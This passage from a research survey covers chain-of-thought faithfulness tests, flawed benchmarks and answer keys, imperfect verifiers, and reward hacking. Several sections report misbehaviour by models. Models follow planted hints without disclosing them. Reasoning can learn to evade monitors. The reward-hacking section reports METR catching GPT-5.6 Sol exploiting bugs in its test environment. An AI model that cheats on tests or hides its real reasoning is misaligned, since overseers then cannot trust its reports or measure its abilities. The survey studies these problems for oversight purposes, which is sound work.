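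A decisive experiment would have to use a current reasoning model's own mistakes, since planted errors may be easier or harder to notice. Researchers could give the model problems whose steps a program can check, such as formal proofs and long calculations, and collect several thousand steps that the program rejects. They would then have the model redo each step many times from the same point, and classify the error as a slip if the model usually gets the step right or as persistent if it keeps making the same error.

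The model would then judge these wrong steps, mixed with correct ones, both within its original chain and in a fresh context that doesn't reveal who wrote them. An equally capable model trained on different data would judge the same steps. Each judge would get the same amount of computation, and the researchers would record missed errors and false alarms separately. They would repeat the test with factual claims and source documents, where the generation-verification gap should be smallest.

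Errors that persist when a model redoes its work matter most, because redoing the work already exposes many slips. If a model trained to verify caught about 80% of its own persistent errors with few false alarms, it could do much of the checking itself. If it caught only 20% and another model caught far more, the checker would need separate weights. If both models missed the same errors, the check would have to come from a program, a document or a person instead of another model.

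## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

If a checker approves every line of a chain of thought, how much we learn about the answer depends on how the lines are connected to it. If the lines prove the answer, it doesn't matter how the model reached it, but most chains aren't proofs. For example, a model may recommend one treatment over another and list four true considerations, but leave out the remark in the patient's notes that determined its choice. Every line would pass a check against medical sources, but a reader would learn little about how the model will choose for the next patient.

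In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a standard definition of faithful reasoning: it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They concede that they have no separate record of that process to compare the chain with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing something and observing the answer or the chain. Some tests check whether the answer depends on the chain and others check whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer, so a chain can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

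### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and others gave models worked examples biased towards certain answers. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought and did not mention it.

Chen and others at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models in 2025. They compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

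A model can also change its answer by chance, so some switches to the hinted answer have nothing to do with the hint, and counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. Chen's group corrected for this using the cases where the model switched to an answer the hint had not suggested. Suppose each question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 30% of questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10%. If chance changes are spread evenly, about 5% of questions reach the hinted answer by chance. The hint then explains 25 of the 30 percentage points, or 83% of the switches to the hinted answer. If 40% of the chains for those switches mention the hint, and the chance switches never do, the corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.83, or about 48%.

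Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer; in another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation; and in a third, somebody had obtained it from the answer key without permission.

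In 10,276 cases, a text hint moved the model to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as the judge, found that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. It also varied by hint, at 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

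DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the 39% that Chen's group reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Young also didn't correct for chance, and doing so would probably have raised the rates further. The two figures therefore don't show that reasoning models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

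A chain that omits the hint may still describe much of the computation. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments for option C, find one that seems good, and choose C because of it. The chain would then report the argument accurately but omit what prompted the search. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the test is better at detecting omissions than at measuring faithfulness as a whole.

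Arcuschin and others (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models, in separate prompts, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. A single contradiction could be chance, but if a model keeps answering yes to both versions of a question, something that neither chain mentions is probably influencing it. The results show that unfaithful reasoning can occur without planted hints, but the test works only for questions that researchers can reverse.

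### Who decides whether a chain mentions the hint?

Researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint in a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion to Young's study, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases.

| Classifier | Chains it counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| A program that searches for telltale phrases | 74.4% |
| The same program, with a panel of language models judging the chains it found nothing in | 82.6% |
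| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer, while the phrase search accepted any mention of the hint. Suppose a chain begins, "The professor says C, but let me work it out," and then gives an argument for C. The phrase search counts this chain as faithful, but a judge checking whether the argument depends on the hint may not.

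The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the combined method (98.9%) but seventh under Claude (68.3%). For the professor hint, the overall rate was 97.3% under the combined method and 53.9% under Claude. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the rule used to judge it, and small differences between models judged under different rules are not evidence that one is more faithful.

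### What the thinking text includes and the answer omits

Reasoning models write a long thinking text, then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for keywords related to the hint. Only the thinking text contained a keyword in 55.4% of cases, both texts did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

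The share of cases with a keyword only in the thinking text again differed widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its thinking texts did. The share also depended on the type of hint. When models followed the professor, the thinking text and the answer usually both mentioned him, but when they followed their supposed earlier answer, 72.2% of the cases had a keyword only in the thinking text.

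Keyword matching is crude. The list includes ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long chain for other reasons, and any word is less likely to appear in a short answer. Young suggests that training causes the gap, not an intention to deceive. Even so, a reader who sees only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint, and in about one case in eight the thinking text has none either.

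### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the chain

Other tests change the chain itself. Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters that wrote short chains, four sentences on average, for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
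- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had another model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the chain of thought to 20%, the model calculated 6% and, because that was not an option, chose 4.67%. The answer depended on the number in the chain, even though the question still gave the correct one.

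On other questions, the chain made hardly any difference. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0 means the change never affected the answer. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for adding mistakes | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
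| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

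If removing part of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, this shows only that the model did not need the missing text to give that answer. The missing text may still be accurate. Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 can also explain why, and Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a conclusion can still be faithful. Tests that plant a mistake in the reasoning are also hard to interpret, because the answer stays the same whether the model corrects the mistake or ignores the reasoning. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so this problem is probably worse for them than for the 2023 model.

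Rewording the written reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing carries a hidden code that helps the model. Accuracy hardly changed after rewording, which is good evidence against such a code in the model tested, but models trained differently might still use one.

Another weakness of cutting a sentence from the chain is that the model may still know what the sentence stated. In 2025, Tutek and others proposed removing that content from the weights instead, by training the model to unlearn the reasoning step, and then checking whether its answer changes. If it does, the model probably used that knowledge, even if it could have answered without writing the sentence. The test works better for steps that state facts, such as which metal has the higher melting point, than for steps the model works out on the spot, such as "so the total is 72". Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so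 the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the step.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what each step relies on with what ought to support it. For each step *Aᵢ*, they find a minimal set of earlier steps, σ(Aᵢ), from which it follows. They then measure how much the remaining earlier steps still affect the model's prediction of *Aᵢ*:

I(Aᵢ ; other earlier steps | question, σ(Aᵢ))

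If the fifth step follows from the second and third, but the fourth also changes how likely the model is to write it, the fifth step depends on the fourth in a way that the argument does not show. The unfaithfulness score is the share of all dependence between steps that the argument does not show. Liu and colleagues report that unfaithfulness in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but had at most a weak and inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a reader cannot infer from a correct answer that the reasoning was faithful. Every term in the score takes the question as given, so the score would not count the direct influence of a professor's opinion stated in the question.

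### When does the answer settle?

Researchers can also try to find where in a chain the model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and GPQA Diamond questions. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal vectors. They also stopped the model mid-chain and forced it to choose an answer, and had a different language model read the chain so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

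On MMLU, the probe and the forced choice predicted the final answer accurately almost from the beginning, while the reader could not identify it until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In one example, the question was what people meant by "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

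On the harder GPQA questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, as one would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

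These results do not prove that the model had decided at the start. A probe can detect a strong inclination that later reasoning might have reversed, and a network can contain information it does not use. The forced choice is better evidence because it shows what the model would answer if its reasoning stopped there. Some of the visible reconsideration also appears to be real. The model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% of steps in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order in which the words and the internal shifts appeared.

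Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, traced the main change in a model's confidence to a single sentence. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded *pᵢ*, its confidence in that answer after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence is 0.30 before the chain and then 0.32, 0.35, 0.91 and 0.93 after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains on MATH problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

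Across three models and four sets of difficult problems, the boundary usually came well before the end of the chain. Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13 to 23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues had excluded problems that the model could solve without a chain, so these results extend what Boppana and colleagues found beyond easy questions. Even when a model needs to write some steps, it often keeps writing after the answer has settled.

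Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for AIME problems by up to five. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of the runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The two conditions are not strictly comparable, because the model saw only the part up to the boundary in the first, but saw the whole chain, with the earlier numbers intact, in the second. Still, the earlier numbers clearly matter a great deal. The later ones matter less, though changing half of them changed more than a quarter of the answers.

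Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they don't affect the answer. Many of these steps recheck the result, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged whether or not it could have found one. If a recheck had overturned the answer, the boundary would probably have moved to a later sentence. The study therefore shows that most late rechecking confirmed the answer the model already had, but not that the rechecking was useless. Researchers could test whether it is useful by planting an error just before the boundary and seeing whether the recheck catches it.

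Before the boundary, the model often held one or more other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. These provisional answers tended to recur when GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same MATH problem again, so they are more likely to come from the problem itself than to be decorative.

The internal vectors may also help to identify unfaithful chains. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) converted the vectors at each layer into the words they made the model more likely to write, and trained a classifier on how these words changed during the chain. With Qwen3, the classifier averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy over five sets of labelled chains, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that judged the written chains averaged about 57%, which suggests that unfaithful chains look much like faithful ones to a reader.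 However, the classifier's accuracy depends on the labels it learned from, and these are hard to establish when nobody can observe the true reasoning process.

### When meaningless text helps

The dots in Lanham's test did not improve accuracy, and accuracy on some questions fell slightly. Wei and colleagues had already found that dots did not help in their control experiment. If dots had helped, the benefit of a chain might have come from extra computation that the words did not describe.

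However, neither group had trained its model to compute while writing dots. Pfau and others did so in 2024 and found that transformers could learn to use meaningless tokens to solve certain artificial problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. The training was difficult and needed close supervision. In those models, the written chain was a row of dots, while the useful computation took place in the layers.

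In 2025, Stechly and others trained small transformers to solve maze-like problems by writing out a search before the solution. They then trained others on searches that belonged to unrelated problems. The second group performed about as well as the first, and sometimes better, so the intermediate text must have helped for some reason other than being a correct record of the search.

Both experiments used small models trained for the purpose, so they do not show that commercial reasoning models work this way. In the television example, a larger model did use the content of its chain. The experiments do show that a gain in accuracy from intermediate text does not prove that the model used the text's meaning. To test that, researchers have to change the content and check whether the answer changes to match.

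### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and others (2025) argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The hint experiments support this, as do the chains that continue after the model has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues note that when training rewards only results, relevant and accurate reasoning tends to help the model earn the reward. Such training doesn't similarly encourage the model to be brief or to reveal early that it has reached a conclusion. A chain can therefore help the model while misleading a reader.

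Others reply that some tasks cannot be done without written steps, and that on those tasks the model must use the steps to compute the answer. Emmons and others argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The theory of transformers supports this view, since a model with too few layers for the cups problem has to write down intermediate arrangements, and an error in one will make the answer wrong. As Young notes, the evaluation group METR also argued in 2025 that thinking text can be informative even when it is not faithful.

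Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish two kinds of influence. A single forward pass is enough for a model to favour option C because a professor did, but the model may well need a chain of thought to solve a competition problem. The hint tests mostly cover influences that need no chain of thought, while the argument from necessity covers computations that do. The same response can contain both. For instance, a model might carry out a long calculation faithfully but choose which quantity to calculate because of a hint it never mentions, in which case someone checking the calculation would find nothing wrong.

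The argument from necessity has two further limits. First, a step the model needs may not be readable, because text can carry information without meaning what it appears to mean, as the experiments with unrelated searches show. Second, what a model needs to write changes as models improve. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, a probe could detect the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's answer earlier than the answers of the smaller models derived from it. If models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more without written steps, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

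*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) builds on the same distinction between tasks where a model needs to reason in words and tasks where it only tends to. The tendency can also be useful for catching bad behaviour, but it is less dependable because training can weaken it. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a chain can leave out much of the computation and still contain enough to predict what the model will do. Models can also learn to hide what a monitor is looking for, so a chain that is informative today may not remain so.

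Tests of a chain of thought have to match the task. On a hard calculation, corrupting a few intermediate values can show whether the answer depends on them. If it does, those values are worth checking. On an easy question or a matter of judgement, the chain may be little more than a plausible argument. Readers who intend to rely on its claims still need to check them, but the claims are weak evidence about why the model answered as it did.

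### Training models to reason more faithfully

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that those answers depend on its written steps, as the earlier comparison of outcome rewards found. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can earn higher rewards while seldom mentioning the shortcuts it takes. To address this, the paper changes training so that the information needed for the answer passes through the chain of thought instead of going directly from the question to the answer.

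Bakker, Anwar and others developed a measure of how much a chain reveals about the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) used it as one of several rewards. In one experiment, a model translated mathematical statements into Lean and earned a reward if the result compiled. A translation that compiles can still be wrong, so another reward depended on a monitor that read only the model's thinking and looked for signs that the model intended an unfaithful or trivial translation. The reward based on their measure was meant to keep the thinking connected to the Lean code, so that the monitor had something useful to read.

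The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar proposed in October 2026 uses this measure as its reward. The model writes *n* chains, z₁ to zₙ, for a prompt *x*, each followed by an output. The reward for chain *i*, whose output is oᵢ, is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the output and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains for that prompt. Averaged over many attempts, this estimates the mutual information between chain and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

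Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token long. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward is zero, because its own chain adds no information about the output beyond what is in the prompt. A vague chain that could precede any answer therefore gets a low reward.

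Two further rules keep the model from exploiting this reward. The first caps the reward for highly informative chains, so training concentrates on the others. The second penalizes the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by inventing a code in which an innocent-looking phrase stands for a particular answer.

The researchers tested whether this training could restore detail that an earlier stage had removed. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered a language model's rating of the chains' completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

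They also tested whether the steps had more effect on the answer. They had the model continue from successively longer beginnings of each chain and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 0.10. The share of chains with at least one such passage rose slightly in every comparison.

| Model and questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with shortened chains, GPQA Diamond | 37.4% | 41.9% |
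| GPT-OSS-120B with ordinary chains, GPQA Diamond | 41.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements with a cue towards one answer | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap in all four rows, so chance could explain any single increase. The chains also grew by about half in the first two rows and roughly doubled in the last two, which gave influential passages more opportunities to appear. Only the model with shortened chains wrote influential passages more densely after the training. The evidence that the steps became more consequential is therefore weak, and weaker than the evidence that readers learned more from the chains.

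The formula explains why one of these two effects can occur without the other. A chain that opens with "The answer is C" and then defends C makes the output easy to predict, even if the model chose C before writing anything. A chain that omits the professor's opinion can also score well, as long as it makes the answer predictable. Bakker and Anwar accept that their aim is weaker than complete faithfulness. They also note that training can succeed by changing what the model does instead of making the chain show why the model does it, and in some of their experiments the model's behaviour changed considerably.

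Liu and colleagues target the connections between steps more directly. They fine-tune a model to base each step on the earlier steps that logically support it, and report better faithfulness by their measure without a loss of accuracy. This would help with hidden dependence between steps in a chain, but it does not address the influence of the prompt.

Another approach is to arrange the task so that the answer has to come from the steps. Radhakrishnan and others (2023) had a model break a question into smaller ones and answer those first, which made its reasoning more faithful by Lanham and colleagues' measures. Lyu and others (2023) had a model translate a question into a program, then ran the program to get the answer. Senatorov and colleagues' graphs work similarly. Because a computer carries out the written steps, we know the answer came from them without a corruption test. But as Lanham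 and colleagues caution, the reasoning may still be post hoc, for instance if the model settles on an answer first and then writes a program that produces it.

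## What happens when the ground truth is missing, wrong or exploited?

Every approach so far depends on a correct reference. Reward-based training needs a correct answer key, a proof checker needs a correct statement of the problem, and retrieval needs an accurate document. Several audits in 2026 found that even carefully prepared references contain many errors. A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, and many questions have no reference.

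### Faulty tests and wrong answer keys

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model succeeds if its repair passes the hidden tests that came with the developers' own repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

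OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so an equivalent fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

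The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The audit left out 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the flawed ones it found make up about 16% of the total. The sample favoured problems whose tests reject good repairs, because those tests make models fail. An audit of failures will mostly miss tests that accept bad repairs, because they make models appear to succeed.

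Memorisation made the scores even harder to interpret. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that has memorised the developers' repair can supply the function name the tests require, so a pass on these problems may reflect memorisation more than programming ability.

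OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied existing solutions.

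The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the tasks passed must include at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these may have had lenient tests. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that accept incomplete repairs, although the agents found this in only 4.1%.

Mathematical answer keys can be wrong too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with recorded answers. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench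 Verified. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed much the same, which suggests that the old version had often marked right answers wrong.

An error in the answer key can also train a model to make mistakes. Suppose six of a model's eight attempts reach the right answer and two reach the wrong answer in the key. Under GRPO, the two wrong attempts each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six right ones each get −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. Usually no attempt will match a wrong key, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The harmful case is most likely when a particular mistake is easy to make, because whoever wrote the key may have made it too.

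### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader accepts all the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts the 50 right ones and about 28 of the 950 wrong ones. Only about 64% of the accepted answers are right, even though the grader catches 97% of the errors.

Sampling more answers does not remove this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system submits a right answer if it makes *N* attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. When the grader accepts every right answer, the formula is

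success = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),  where s = p + (1 − p)f.

As in the earlier equation for accepted solutions, *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that pass. The chance that any given attempt passes is *s*. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first, p / s, stays the same. The results below are for *p* = 5% and *f* = 3%.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the system submits a right answer |
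|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% |
| 30 | 79% | 58% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% |

With up to about ten attempts, the grader performs almost as well as a perfect one. With a hundred, at least one answer is nearly always right, but the system submits a wrong one more than a third of the time. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of this kind of sampling assume an accurate verifier, which is rarely available in practice.

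Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, to accept or reject programs. They then used a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

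They also gave each right program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a loss. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computation. The earlier example shows why, since an accepted answer that is right 64% of the time has an expected value of 0.64 − 0.36 × 4, or about −0.8, which is worse than submitting nothing. The models are now old, but the calculation applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

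A stronger model's output can be more reliable overall even when tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from a weak model, Vicuna-7B. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, about 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, the figure is 88%. Anyone who replaces a model therefore has to measure again how many errors the checker misses.

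In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects training data in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a solution that a verifier accepted and one that it rejected. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to experts | Wrong, according to a reasoning model (32B) | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5 (72B) |
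|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

In the hardest group, about half of the accepted solutions were wrong, and both language models missed at least half of those errors. Allowing more attempts per problem therefore produced more training data but not a better model. A Llama model averaged 21.7% on five mathematics tests with two attempts per problem and 20.7% with up to 16, which gave it three times as many training examples. The difference is small, so the extra data may have been useless rather than harmful.

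Stricter checking can reduce the share of tasks solved. In Iyengar's data on software agents, submitting a single attempt unchecked solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting it only if a language model rated it at least 50% likely to be right solved 25.1%, because the filter discarded good repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar proposes measuring the model and the checker on a small set of labelled tasks, then using the formula to decide how many attempts to make and how strict to be. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within a percentage point of the best available choice. The method needs less ground truth but still requires some for the labelled set.

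### Reward hacking

The examples above use a fixed error rate for the grader, but training can raise it. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting the check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. The model does not need to intend this, since training by reward strengthens any behavior that passes the check.

Suppose the model in the earlier example learns during training to write wrong answers that the grader accepts 30% of the time instead of 3%, while the share of right answers stays at 5%. The measured pass rate rises from about 8% to 33%, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 64% to 15%. A developer who sees only the pass rate would conclude that the model has become four times as good. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for this reason when they trained R1-Zero, but a test suite with gaps can have the same weakness.

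In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR, an independent group, from measuring how capable OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR (2026) evaluated the model by its time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

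| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success clearly makes the result too high, while counting it as failure may make it too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark results from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

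METR found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an outside evaluator cannot tell whether a model is cheating less or hiding it better without deep access to the company's systems.

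### Rewards unrelated to correctness

A rising test score is weak evidence that the reward was accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and others (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using an accurate reward and several deliberately bad ones. Rewarding right answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 24 for rewarding wrong answers and about 21 for assigning rewards at random.

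The Qwen model already tended to work through problems by writing code, without running it, and it was more often right when it did so. Training made this habit more common even when the reward was useless. The models were not exploiting a check, since a random reward offers nothing to exploit. Rulin Shao and others attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how much a single update can gain, which can favour responses the model already tends to give. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit.

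This supports Yue and colleagues' claim that training on checkable answers mostly brings out what a model can already do, at least for this family of models. It also means that when a new reward improves a Qwen model's mathematics, researchers can't credit the reward's accuracy until they show that it beats a random reward and works on other models.

### Why models guess

Some errors arise in pretraining, before anyone applies a reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead a model to produce hallucinations, which they define as plausible but false statements, even if every document it learned from were true. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

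Their argument turns a text generator into a classifier. Suppose someone mixes true statements with random plausible falsehoods, half of each, and accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model rarely generated falsehoods, this classifier would be good at telling true from false. So if no classifier can separate them, the model must generate falsehoods. The precise result is

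error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V / E − δ.

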